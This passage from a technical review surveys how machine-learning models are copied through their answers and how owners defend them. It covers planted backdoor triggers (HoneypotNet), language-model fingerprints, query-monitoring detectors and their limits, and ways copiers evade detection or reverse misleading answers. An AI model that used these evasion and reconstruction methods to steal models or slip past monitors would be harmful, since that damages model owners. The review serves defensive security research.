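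The copier's choice of queries also mattered. When the copier used the original's own CIFAR-10 training images, only 29.2% of the new marks reached the copy, less than half as many as with surrogate photographs. This is partly because the service weakens the trend when the original is at least 95% confident, to protect customers. Familiar queries therefore carry less of the mark, but still enough for a test.

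The two groups seem to disagree about how long that test must be. Jia and colleagues needed fewer than 100 queries even for their weakest result on CIFAR-10, while Xu and colleagues calculate 7,730 for a copy that repeats 10% of planted answers. Much of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Jia's group accepted 95% confidence, which would be thin evidence in court, while Xu's group allowed one false alarm in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a real copy. Their formula,

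*N* = 2(*Z*_(*α*/2) + *Z*_*β*)² / *d*²,

also treats the success rate *d* as a standardised difference, which is very cautious when false matches are rare. (Here *α* and *β* are the two error rates, and each *Z* is the matching number of standard deviations.) If independent models matched 1% of the time, a direct binomial calculation shows that about 200 queries would meet the same standard, with ten matches as the threshold. If they matched 10% of the time, no number of queries would separate them from this copy.

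### HoneypotNet

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) plants a weakness that works on almost any picture, whereas earlier schemes plant answers to particular pictures. It builds on a weakness that image networks already have. A single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, pushes a network towards a wrong answer when added to almost any picture. HoneypotNet adjusts the original model's answers so that a copy trained on them becomes vulnerable to a pattern the owner chooses.

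The owner keeps the original network but replaces its last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. The new honeypot layer computes

*H*(*x*) = *W* · *F*feat(*x*) + *b*,

where *F*feat(*x*) is the list of features and *W* and *b* are the only numbers that training changes. The owner therefore needs neither the original training data nor the computing power to retrain the whole network.

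To choose *W* and *b*, the owner simulates a copier with a small network, the shadow model, and 5,000 assorted photographs from the web. Training repeats three steps 30 times:

1. *Simulated copying.* The owner sends the photographs through the honeypot layer and trains the shadow model on the answers.
2. *Making the trigger.* The owner adjusts the pixels of a small square until pasting it onto a picture makes the shadow model choose the target class. The square is 6 by 6 pixels for the CIFAR tasks and 28 by 28 for larger images, and it always sits near the upper-left corner.
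3. *Adjusting the honeypot layer.* The owner trains *W* and *b* to agree with the original on ordinary pictures and to choose the target class when the trigger is present.

With *δ* for the trigger and *L* for the cross-entropy, the third step minimises

average over photographs *x* of *L*(*H*(*x*), *F*(*x*)) + *L*(*H*(*x* + *δ*), target class).

The owner never shows the trigger to the copier. But the layer's weakness to the trigger slightly affects the probabilities for ordinary pictures, and repeating the simulation favours changes that a copy will learn.

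Wang and colleagues tested five copying methods, each with 30,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. Between 56.99% and 92.35% of triggered pictures made the copies choose the target class. These are the results for Knockoff Nets, with soft labels, and for Black-Box Dissector, a method that uses only hard labels:

| Task | Copying method | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Triggered pictures put in the target class |
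|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Black-Box Dissector | 76.6% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Black-Box Dissector | 40.0% | 38.8% | 80.1% |
| 200 bird species | Knockoff Nets | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| 200 bird species | Black-Box Dissector | 33.0% | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 256 kinds of object | Knockoff Nets | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |
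| 256 kinds of object | Black-Box Dissector | 50.5% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

Hard labels didn't help the copier, although they weakened several defences meant to spoil a copy. The copy's architecture mattered more. Across five architectures and four tasks, the trigger's success rate ranged from 51.68% to 97.16%, with both extremes on CIFAR-10.

To check a suspect model, the owner pastes the trigger onto pictures from other classes and measures what share the suspect puts in the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest 10% as an example threshold. This easily separated copies of protected models, which reached 52% to 93%, from copies of undefended ones, which stayed at about 2% or less.

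The binomial calculation doesn't apply here, because every triggered picture has the same target class. One shared weakness could make an independent model fail on all of them. Larger triggers increase this risk. On CIFAR-10, once the squares exceeded 6 by 6 pixels, the original model began to misclassify the pictures even with its normal output layer, which nobody had trained to respond to the trigger. An owner would have to test the trigger on many independent models before treating 10% as proof.

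HoneypotNet assumes that the owner can't tell a copier's queries from a customer's, so it gives everyone the same slightly altered answers. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation and the diverse ensemble, it therefore doesn't need copiers to send unfamiliar queries. Only the picture with the square has to be unfamiliar, and the owner sends that one itself. However, the copiers in these tests all sent general photographs much like those in the simulation, so the tests don't show how well the weakness passes to a copy trained on pictures like those customers send.

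### The ethics of planting a weakness

Wang and colleagues also propose using the trigger against a model once the owner has confirmed that it is a copy. The owner can force a wrong answer by adding the square to any picture, and they expect this threat to make the copier abandon the model. But the copy's ordinary users would notice nothing, because its accuracy on pictures without the square is almost unchanged. To do damage, somebody would have to get the square into those users' pictures, which would harm people who may not know that the model is a copy. If a clinic used the copy to grade eye disease, its patients would be at risk.

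The owner also can't control who receives the weakness. Some people train models on a service's answers with permission, or for research, and their models would acquire it too. The original model has the same weakness, so anyone who discovered the trigger square could fool the paid service. Wang and colleagues argue that this adds no risk for the original, because only the honeypot layer contains the weakness, but that layer produces the answers customers pay for and is trained to respond to the trigger.

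Planted answers to fixed secret pictures are easier to justify because they give the owner evidence without giving anyone a general way to control what the copy does with other pictures. An owner who only wants to prove copying has little reason to plant anything more powerful.

### Planted answers in language models

For a language model, the owner plants a secret prompt and the answer the model should give. The answer can be a whole phrase, so if it is arbitrary, a chance match is far less likely than with a ten-class classifier. Answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France is not evidence of copying, because unrelated models would give the same answer.

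*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to plant these pairs, which the literature calls fingerprints. In the simplest, the owner continues training the model on the pairs until it reproduces them. Some schemes merge the parameters of a marked model with those of another. Others use knowledge editing, which changes selected parameters to alter a particular association. Early schemes used strange prompts or random answers. Later ones tend to pair natural-sounding prompts with related but improbable answers, or spread the prompt over several turns of conversation.

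A good pair shouldn't make the model worse at other tasks. The marked model should give the answer reliably while other models don't. The answer should survive further training and changes in how the host runs the model, and the prompt shouldn't attract attention. These demands conflict, because an ordinary prompt with a plausible answer is easier to hide but more likely to get the same answer from an unrelated model.

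Most of these schemes target someone who has the model's parameters. Nasery and colleagues assume that the suspect runs the marked model itself, perhaps after further training, and lets the public query it. This happened in 2024, when the developers of Llama3-V released a model derived from another team's without proper credit. They withdrew it after outsiders compared the two models' answers. The same year, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, an internal model that a company had shared privately with early users.

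Somebody who copies a language model through its answers trains another model on the replies to ordinary prompts and has no reason to send the secret prompt. A pair that the original has only memorised is therefore unlikely to carry over to the copy, like the "yes" at −1 in Jia and colleagues' small network. A mark has to appear in the ordinary replies to reach such a copy.

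## The case that copiers can ask ordinary questions

Someone copying the dog classifier could send it photographs of dogs, and defences such as Adaptive Misinformation and the diverse ensemble would treat these much like a customer's queries. Sceptics argue that a real copier would do this, and that the published defences work mainly against copiers who make their task needlessly hard by sending other kinds of images.

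If a copier's queries follow the same distribution as customers' queries, any test of single queries must flag the same share of both. A detector that catches 95% of the copier's queries will then also flag 95% of the customers'. The remaining dispute is over how closely a copier can match customers' queries and what it must give up to do so.

### Photographs of the right subject

Atli, Szyller and colleagues made the sceptics' case in 2019, in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, after building a detector that worked well. They first repeated Knockoff Nets against five image classifiers, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and got copies with 53.5% to 94.8% accuracy. Then they trained a filter for each classifier. They took a network that had already learned from ImageNet, left it unchanged, and fitted a simple classifier to its features to separate the original's training images from 90,000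 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they also tried the original's top probability, the score that Adaptive Misinformation uses, though without outlier exposure:

| Task of the original | Copier's queries the filter caught | Customers' queries it let through | Copier's queries the top probability caught at the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 56% | 87% |
| 200 bird species | 93% | 93% | 48% |
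| 5 grades of eye disease | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 28% |

The copier's queries here were new ImageNet photographs. Photographs from OpenImages, which were not used to build the filter, gave almost the same results. The top probability did worst on eye disease, probably because that classifier assigned a grade with high probability to any picture.

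The filter failed on the classifier of general objects, whose customers send pictures much like those in ImageNet. It flagged 44% of customers' queries and still missed more than a third of the copier's. Filtering by the top probability caught more of the copier's queries at that setting, but only 13% when the owner let 95% of customers' queries through.

Atli and colleagues argued from this failure that a copier who knows the task can collect unlabelled pictures of the right kind from search engines, research datasets and data vendors, and would then be "virtually undetectable". They considered this an inherent limit of every method based on detecting out-of-distribution queries, but did not run an attack with such pictures.

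The retinal scans in these experiments came from a public competition on the website Kaggle, although such scans are the standard example when people object that some data are scarce. Badly chosen pictures can also ruin a copy. When Atli and colleagues used the retinal scans as queries against the other four classifiers, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9%.

### Nonsense text

With text, a copier may not need sensible queries at all. Krishna and colleagues copied language classifiers built on BERT by sending them random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary. Some tasks needed a little structure. For sentence pairs, the second "sentence" repeated the first with three words changed. For questions about a paragraph, they drew the question's words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. They also tried real Wikipedia text with the same tricks:

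| Task | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Estimated cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | $62 |
| Sentence pairs | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | $388 |
| Questions about a paragraph (word overlap) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | $5 |

The last copy is poor, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, which cost about $516, it reached 72.7%.

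The queries meant little to people. Three volunteers matched the models' answers on 22% of random-word questions and 23% of Wikipedia ones, compared with 77% of real questions. The copies could learn from these queries because they started from BERT, which gave them a good representation of English. When Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network that did not start from BERT, it scored only 43 to 56 using random-word questions, compared with 70 to 80 when it learned from the original model's answers to real questions.

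Such nonsense is easy to recognise. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on the original model's outputs and internal features to separate real inputs from the Wikipedia queries. It was about 99% accurate on these queries and on random words, which it had not seen in training, and 87.4% accurate on real sentence pairs with their words shuffled. The service would then return random answers to any query the classifier flagged.

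The researchers expected their classifier to stop only naive copiers. It had learned from a single kind of nonsense query, so a copier could look for another kind that passes. They did not test it against copiers who adapt. The classifier also can't help when copiers can easily collect real queries, and it might flag honest customers who write about unusual subjects.

A second defence trained the original model to reply "no answer" to unanswerable questions. The model gave this reply to 97.2% of the random-word queries but only 78.6% of the Wikipedia ones. On answerable questions, the original scored 82.1, the copy made with random-word queries scored 26.6, and the copy made with Wikipedia queries scored 67.6. A copier could also discard the "no answer" replies.

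In all these tests, the more ordinary queries produced better copies, so a copier who moves towards ordinary text to escape detection may also gain accuracy. But in the film-review test in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, the copier lost nine points of accuracy by blending in. The paper's detector compares a whole batch of queries with several random batches of ordinary traffic, so the copier had to make the mixture of reviews look ordinary as well as each review.

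### Generators that start with realistic pictures

The early query generators started from noise and improved slowly, which made them expensive and easy to notice. A copier can now download a generator that already makes realistic pictures. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the names of the original's classes. A language model turns each name into many short descriptions with different backgrounds, poses, lighting and styles, and a text-to-image model draws the queries from them. The originals in this test were large public image networks that an owner had adapted to a task by training a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA.

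To measure how closely the queries resembled the original's training images, Wang and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance. It converts every picture into a list of features with a standard image network, then compares the averages *μ* and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

distance = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The distance is 0 when both averages and covariances match. Knockoff Nets drew its queries from three million captioned web photographs, and a method called E³ chose those whose captions best fitted the class names:

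| Task of the original | Knockoff Nets | E³ | Truong and colleagues' generator | StolenLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 51.44 | 41.57 | 220.53 | 2.14 |
| 256 kinds of object | 8.94 | 4.29 | 179.45 | 5.59 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 22.01 | 6.68 | 225.84 | 6.93 |
| 101 kinds of food | 50.04 | 25.51 | 188.29 | 19.54 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 55.77 | 34.82 | 204.79 | 16.63 |

The bird result is the most extreme. On two tasks, well-chosen real photographs were slightly closer than generated ones, so a copier can sometimes send familiar-looking queries without using a generator. The distance describes whole sets of pictures and isn't a detection test, so a detector that looks for traces of image generators, as Model-Guardian does, might still catch pictures that score as close.

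With 10,000 queries, StolenLoRA's copy of the bird classifier reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the Knockoff Nets copy and 88.1% for the original. On food, the Knockoff Nets copy did better, at 82.5% against 79.0%. These copies started from the same public network as the original. Familiar queries mattered much more when the copies started from a different network. On birds, StolenLoRA's copy then reached 45.7%, and the Knockoff Nets copy reached 6.8%.

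Wang and colleagues also tested a defence similar to the diverse ensemble. They trained two sets of added parameters to be accurate but disagree with each other, and answered each query with one of them at random. On birds, this cut the accuracy of the Knockoff Nets copy from 70.9% to 20.8%, a loss of 50 points. StolenLoRA's copy lost about 23 points, and a second version of StolenLoRA lost fewer than 10. This is direct evidence that such defences weaken as queries become more familiar.

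However, the second version is also resilient partly because some of the copy's accuracy comes from the generator. This version uses the class requested from the generator as each picture's label, and queries the original model only about pictures on which the copy disagrees with that label or is unsure. This partly supports Kariyappa and Qureshi's view that a copier who can get the right labelled inputs has less need to copy anything.

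Thesia and Suthar built DiMEx, which uses a ready-made generator, Stable Diffusion, to find useful images to send to the original model. Stable Diffusion turns a compact list of numbers into an image. DiMEx searches for lists whose images make the original model as uncertain as possible, as measured by the entropy −Σ *yₖ* log *yₖ* of its answer. It then sends slight variations of each image, so that the copy learns how small changes to the image affect the answer.

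The main advantage of DiMEx's realistic start is speed. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, the DiMEx copy agreed with the original on 41.5% of inputs after 2,000 queries, compared with 35.4% for Knockoff Nets and 25.1% for Truong and colleagues' generator. After 100,000 queries, the figures were 83.1%, 79.2% and 85.2%, so DiMEx no longer gave the best copy.

DiMEx also shows that a realistic picture can still be unfamiliar to the classifier. It is designed to find images on which the original model spreads its probability most evenly, and a low top probability triggers Adaptive Misinformation. Thesia and Suthar did not test DiMEx against that defence.

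### Judging accounts, reconstructions and agreement

Defenders have responded by looking at more than the original model's confidence in a single query. One early method, *PRADA* (2018), measures the distances between a user's queries. For ordinary users these distances roughly follow a bell curve, while a copier who makes small changes to a few real images produces a different pattern. VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), keeps each user's recent queries in a queue and compares them as a group with the training data.

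Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, developed this approach into D-ADD. The service stores the features of an account's latest *N* queries and groups them by the class that the original assigns. For each class *c*, it calculates *d_c*, which has the same formula as the distance above but uses the original's own features. It compares the account's queries in that class with the training images of that class. The suspicion score is

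Σ over *c* of (*n_c* / *N*) · *d_c*,

where *n_c* is the number of queries in the class. Comparing class by class means that a customer who only ever sends pictures of three breeds doesn't look suspicious for ignoring the rest. A suspicious account receives random labels.

SAME, the detector by Xie and colleagues, hides parts of each query and tries to restore them. It needs no account history, so a copier can't evade it by opening more accounts. Mei's group set its detector to flag a fixed share of customers, while Xie's group set SAME to catch a fixed share of copiers' queries.

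| Detector | Original's task | Copier's queries | Copier's queries caught | Customers' queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-ADD, 8 queries at a time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100% | 5% |
| D-ADD, 256 at a time | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 5% |
| D-ADD, 16 at a time, customers' photographs from another collection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98–99% | 5% |
| D-ADD, 16 at a time, customers' digits from another collection | MNIST | Clothing | 86–92% | 5% |
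| SAME, single queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95% | 44% |
| SAME, single queries | CIFAR-10 | Altered real photographs | 95% | 57–58% |
| SAME, single queries | CIFAR-10 | Generated images | 95% | 8–13% |
| SAME, single queries | MNIST | Altered real digits | 95% | 27–29% |

Looking at several queries together makes a large difference. In the first test, when each method flagged 5% of customers' queries, checking the top probability missed 34% of the copier's queries and PRADA missed 96%. D-ADD also reduced the accuracy of copies to near that of random guessing. A Knockoff Nets copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 87.1% accuracy to 10.3%, while the original lost at most 0.1 points on any task.

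SAME's false alarms are a bigger problem than the table suggests, because most queries come from customers. Xie and colleagues ran a test on CIFAR-10 in which 1% of queries came from a copier. To catch 95% of the copier's queries, SAME had to flag 61% of the customers' queries, so about one flag in 65 would have been correct. On handwritten digits, it flagged 3.9% of the customers' queries, and about one flag in five would have been correct.

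None of these copiers sent only images that resembled the training data. Mei and colleagues state that D-ADD depends on customers' queries being closer to the training data than copiers' queries are. They tested a copier who tries to hide by mixing in familiar images, but when 5,000 of these made up a tenth of the queries, the CIFAR-10 copy reached only 25.9%.

A copy they trained on the 5,000 familiar images alone reached 70.8%, and one trained on 600 handwritten digits reached 88.8%. D-ADD should answer these queries truthfully, since they look like a customer's. These figures partly fill the gap that Atli's group left. A few hundred or a few thousand familiar inputs can produce a mediocre or fairly good copy without surrogate data that might arouse suspicion. For CIFAR-100, 5,000 images gave only 36.6%, so harder tasks need more images.

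StolenLoRA could supply many more such images. On birds, it nearly eliminates the kind of distance that D-ADD measures, though in a different network's features. D-ADD might therefore let StolenLoRA's images through, but Mei and colleagues tested it only against surrogate photographs and images from two older generators. A copier could also spread queries across many accounts so that none sends enough to be judged.

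Thesia and Suthar propose a defence against DiMEx that makes two checks. First, it trains several small models on different parts of the original's data and counts how many agree with the original about a query. They expect the small models to disagree with the original about pictures that DiMEx has tuned to the original alone. Second, it follows an account's queries through the original's feature space. If *h_t* holds the features of query *t*, the step from the previous query is *v_t* = *h_t* − *h_(t−1)*, and the service averages the cosine between successive steps. If a copier keeps improving its queries, they should tend to move in one direction.

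Without a defence, the attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 84.9%. PRADA lowered this to 61.2%, the agreement check to 55.4%, the direction check to 41.2%, and the two checks together to 21.6%. Customers lost 1.4 points of accuracy. Thesia and Suthar give no false-alarm rate, so these results are hard to compare with those for the other detectors.

The theory behind the second check predicts that the cosine between consecutive steps will average about 0 for a customer's unrelated queries, but it should average about −0.5. If one query lies far to the left of the others, the step towards it goes left and the next step goes right. The images within each DiMEx cloud should zigzag in the same way, so it is unclear which part of the attack the check detects. A copier could make detection harder by running several searches at once and alternating between them.

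### Training without a detector

MISLEADER, the defence by Cheng and colleagues that needs no detector, replaces the original *V* with a new model *D* that gives customers the same answers but is harder to copy. During training, a simulated copier *S* learns from *D*'s answers to altered versions *x̃* of the training images. The objective is

min over *D*, max over *S*, of [ average of *L*(*V*(*x*), *D*(*x*)) − *λ* · average of *L*(*S*(*x̃*), *D*(*x̃*)) ],

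where *L* measures the mismatch between two answers. The first term keeps *D* close to the original on unaltered images. The second is the simulated copier's remaining error. In each round, *S* takes a few steps to reduce this error, and then *D* takes a step that raises it while staying accurate for customers. Cheng and colleagues chose *λ* between 0.001 and 0.1, so accuracy for customers counts for much more.

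Copying worked best in their tests when the copy and the deployed model had the same architecture. MISLEADER deploys the average of three architectures, so a copy that uses only one cannot match it. Averaging also helps customers by raising accuracy from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100.

| Task | Copier's method | No defence | Best rival defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
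| CIFAR-100 | Generated queries, soft labels | 58.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Generated queries, hard labels | 72.6% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 90.2% | 45.8% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 59.2% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 53.0% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

These are good results, but they don't test the claim that the defence works against familiar queries. Two of the five rows use generated images. Cheng and colleagues describe the surrogate data for the other three as similar to the training data, but don't name it. Their figures for the undefended model and the diverse ensemble, however, match those in the ensemble's 2021 paper. If they used the same queries as that paper, every copier in the table sent unfamiliar inputs.

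Cheng and colleagues again make an assumption about queries, this time that the altered training images will overlap with what copiers send. A copier's dog photographs probably would overlap with them, but so would customers' photographs, which also vary in framing and lighting. The owner then wants the same answers to be right for customers and hard for a copier to learn from.

Guo and colleagues' concession about close queries and large budgets therefore applies to MISLEADER too. MISLEADER can still help by making *D* slower for a copier to learn, which matters if queries are expensive.

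The two theorems in the paper don't change this. The first assumes that copiers and customers send the same kinds of input, but it only bounds how far the objective measured on a sample can differ from its true value, not how badly the copier will do. The second shows that the copy's error on real inputs differs from its error on generated queries by at most a multiple of the distance between the two kinds of input. Cheng and colleagues take this as a reason that generated queries make worse copies, but it is only an upper limit on the difference, and it matters only when the queries are unlike the real inputs.

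### What watching queries can't achieve

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives a limit on how often a service can detect a copier if it sees every query but can't link accounts by payment or network data. Suppose that in any week, with probability *π*, some group of honest users behaves exactly as the copier's accounts would, independently of everyone else. Then even the best monitor that raises a false alarm in at most a share *α* of weeks can detect the copier in at most a share *α*/*π* of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the copier at most 20% of the time.

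A copier who differs slightly from honest users is detectable in principle, but only after a delay. If *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the distributions of a weekly suspicion score with and without the copier, the best test needs on average about

ln(1/*α*) / *D*(*P*₁‖*P*₀) weeks,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Halving the divergence doubles the wait.

Staying hidden can be expensive when a service handles many subjects and the copier wants only one. The copier's best disguise is then to send real users' questions, with slightly more on the subject it wants. If honest users devote a share *p* of their queries to that subject, then over *n* queries the copier can safely add only about

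√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) *n* ln(1/*α*) )

useful ones to the *pn* that an honest user would send anyway. In Khilar's example, *p* is 1.48% and *n* is 19,680. The copier gets about 291 useful queries by behaving normally and 51 more by cheating.

This reasoning helps the owner of a dog classifier much less. Almost every honest query is a photograph of a dog, so *p* is close to 1 and a copier who behaves exactly like a customer wastes almost no queries. Unfamiliarity is therefore a poor signal of copying for a specialised model whenever suitable inputs are easy to find.

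Khilar also tested monitors on real chatbot traffic with 50 simulated copying accounts. In later weeks held out for a final test, a monitor that compared accounts with one another caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. In the earlier weeks used for development, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. Campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the copy at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. But the copier's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. When they made up 2.5% or less, no monitor was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

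If an owner can't tell copiers from customers, it can still limit how many answers anyone receives. *OML* (2024), which concerns models that run only with their owner's authorisation, includes a theorem on how low that limit must be. To stop a copier learning the model to within an error *ε*, except with probability *δ*, the owner must keep the number of independent authorised answers below

*c* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²,

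where *d* measures the model's complexity and *c* is a constant. An owner willing to let copies come twice as close can allow four times as many answers. The theorem doesn't fix *c*, so it gives no actual number for a real service. Any limit also applies to honest customers, and a copier can get around it by opening more accounts. Atli and colleagues considered charging everyone in advance for more than 100,000 queries to make extra accounts too expensive, but noted that this would exclude customers who couldn't afford it.

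## Whether a copier can filter out or undo the misleading answers

In most tests of the defences described so far, the copier trains on whatever answers come back. But a copier who suspects that some answers are false can discard them, keep only the top class, average the answers to several versions of a picture, or try to calculate the original model's true answer. These methods don't require familiar inputs, but they work only if the defence leaves some correct information in the answers.

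### Discarding answers

A copier can discard false answers if they look different from true ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested making the two equally confident, but a copier can get around that by checking the answers against another model. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on another's answers to unrelated photographs, and kept a photograph only if a public model that matches images to text put it in the same class. They did this to avoid copying planted marks, but the same check should catch many false labels. If a service labels a cat "dachshund" and the public model matches it most closely to "husky", the copier drops the picture.

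Checking answers with a public model works only if that model is accurate on the subject. It is probably good at identifying dog breeds and bad at grading eye disease, so the check is least reliable for the models that are hardest to replace.

The diverse ensemble gives no false answers for a copier to filter out, since every answer is the real output of one of its members. The copier could instead drop any picture whose altered versions get contradictory labels, but Kariyappa and colleagues did not test this.

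### Keeping only the top class

Some defences alter the probabilities but not the top class, on the assumption that copiers want the probabilities. A copier who keeps only the top class then gets the same labels that an undefended model would give.

This response undoes most of the protection from QUEEN, a defence that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, designed to push a copy's training backwards. QUEEN tracks how much of each class a user's queries have covered. Once the coverage passes a threshold, the service estimates the copy's current answer *ŷ′* with several small models of its own, and returns an answer as close as possible to

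*ỹ* = 2*ŷ′* − *ŷ*,

where *ŷ* is the true answer. Suppose the copy currently gives a picture 50% husky, 30% Pomeranian and 20% others, and the true answer is 60%, 25% and 15%. The service returns 40%, 35% and 25%, so training lowers the copy's husky probability when it should rise. But husky is still the top class.

On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on the misleading answers reached 10.0% accuracy, the same as guessing. When the copier kept only the top class from each answer, accuracy rose to 81.2%, compared with 83.8% for a hard-label copy of the undefended model. On 200 bird species, the corresponding figures were 0.5%, 69.9% and 73.1%. A copier whose first copy does no better than guessing will notice, and can retrain on the top classes without sending another query.

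Adaptive Misinformation and the diverse ensemble resist this better because they change the top class too.

### Averaging over altered pictures

The diverse ensemble uses a secret hash to select which of its five members answers each picture, so a copier can't obtain the smoothly varying average of all five. But a copier can send several altered versions of the picture, which may reach different members.

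Kariyappa and colleagues tested this against their own defence. For each picture, the copier sent five versions with random rotation, shift, scaling, shear and changes of colour and brightness. It averaged the five answers and trained the copy to give the average for the unaltered picture. This took five times as many queries. The other conditions were those of their main test with Knockoff Nets and soft labels:

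| Task | No defence | Diverse ensemble, one query per picture | Diverse ensemble, five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

On CIFAR-100, averaging restored almost all the performance that the copy had lost to the defence. On both CIFAR-100 and Flowers-17, it roughly cancelled the effect of the diversity training, leaving the copies about as good as copies of an ordinary ensemble, whose members had not been trained to disagree. Averaging did not improve the copy of the clothing classifier, and it made the CIFAR-10 copy worse.

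The secret hash explains part of this. A copier who knew the hash could look for tiny changes that send a picture to each member, and would get a nearly exact average of the members' answers. A copier who doesn't know it has to make large random changes, and Kariyappa and colleagues found that the hash still sent most altered CIFAR-10 pictures to the same member. Even if the hash had scattered them at random, five altered versions of a picture would have reached only 3.4 of the five members on average, and all five 4% of the time.

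Large changes to a picture also introduce errors. The service answers a tilted and recoloured picture, but the copier attaches that answer to the original. If the members respond differently to the two versions, the average of their answers is not accurate for either one. When the changes add this error without reaching more members, the copy can be worse than if the pictures had been left unaltered.

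Averaging itself probably harmed the copy on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues did not try averaging against an undefended model, which would have isolated this effect, but two later groups did. Chen and colleagues averaged over rotated and shifted versions, which lowered the accuracy of a copy of an undefended classifier from 87.4% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 66.7% to 64.3% on CIFAR-100. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Model-Guardian, the detector of generated queries, averaged over three cropped or mirrored versions, and the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.9%. Milder changes therefore do less harm, but they are also less likely to reach another member of the ensemble. It is unclear why accuracy fell so much more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size.

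Averaging the answers to altered versions of an image should do little against Adaptive Misinformation, because all the versions get similar false answers. In Tang and colleagues' bird test, averaging lowered the copy's score from 52.1% to 49.1%.

A defence that draws fresh random answers is easier to beat, because the copier doesn't have to alter the picture. MisGUIDE, for example, gives a flagged query a random answer 70% of the time. If it draws again each time a query is repeated, a copier who sends the same picture ten times to a ten-class model will get the true class about 3.7 times on average, and each other class about 0.7 times.

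### Reconstructing the true answer

A copier who knows how a service alters its answers may be able to reverse the alteration. For example, if Prediction Poisoning moves 30% of the weight to beagle, the copier can recover the original probabilities of the other breeds by dividing their altered probabilities by 0.7. Model-Guardian's alteration is just as reversible, since it adds the same number to every class and rescales the total. The copier can work out that number from the smallest probabilities in confident answers, which would otherwise be close to zero.

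Real alterations are usually more complicated, so Chen, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *D-DAE*, had a network learn the reversal. Their attack has three steps:

1. Classifiers examine the service's answers and identify which defence it uses.
2. The copier trains small models of its own and applies the same defence to their answers. This gives pairs of true and altered answers.
3. A network learns from these pairs to turn altered answers back into true ones. The copier passes the service's answers through it before training the copy.

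*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by a team with some of the same members, describes a framework for breaking defences that alter answers.

For a copier that wants the smallest squared error, the best possible reconstruction is the average of all the true answers that could have led to the answer received. Tang and colleagues approximated this average with a lookup table, in an attack called Partial Bayes. To build the table, the copier makes up a million plausible true answers and applies the defence to each. It then finds the entries whose altered answers match the one received and averages their true versions. D-DAE+, a variant, trains D-DAE's network on the same table.

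Chen and colleagues compared these attacks on several defences of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The copier sent 50,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the copy had the same architecture as the original. All the originals had outlier exposure, with house numbers as the outliers:

| What the copier does with the answers | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction Poisoning | ModelGuard-W | QUEEN |
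|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them as received | 87.4% | 83.2% | 84.6% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| Keeps the top class | 83.8% | 82.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
| Averages over altered pictures | 65.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 53.2% | 10.0% |
| Reconstructs with D-DAE | 87.4% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% |
| Reconstructs with D-DAE+ | 87.4% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
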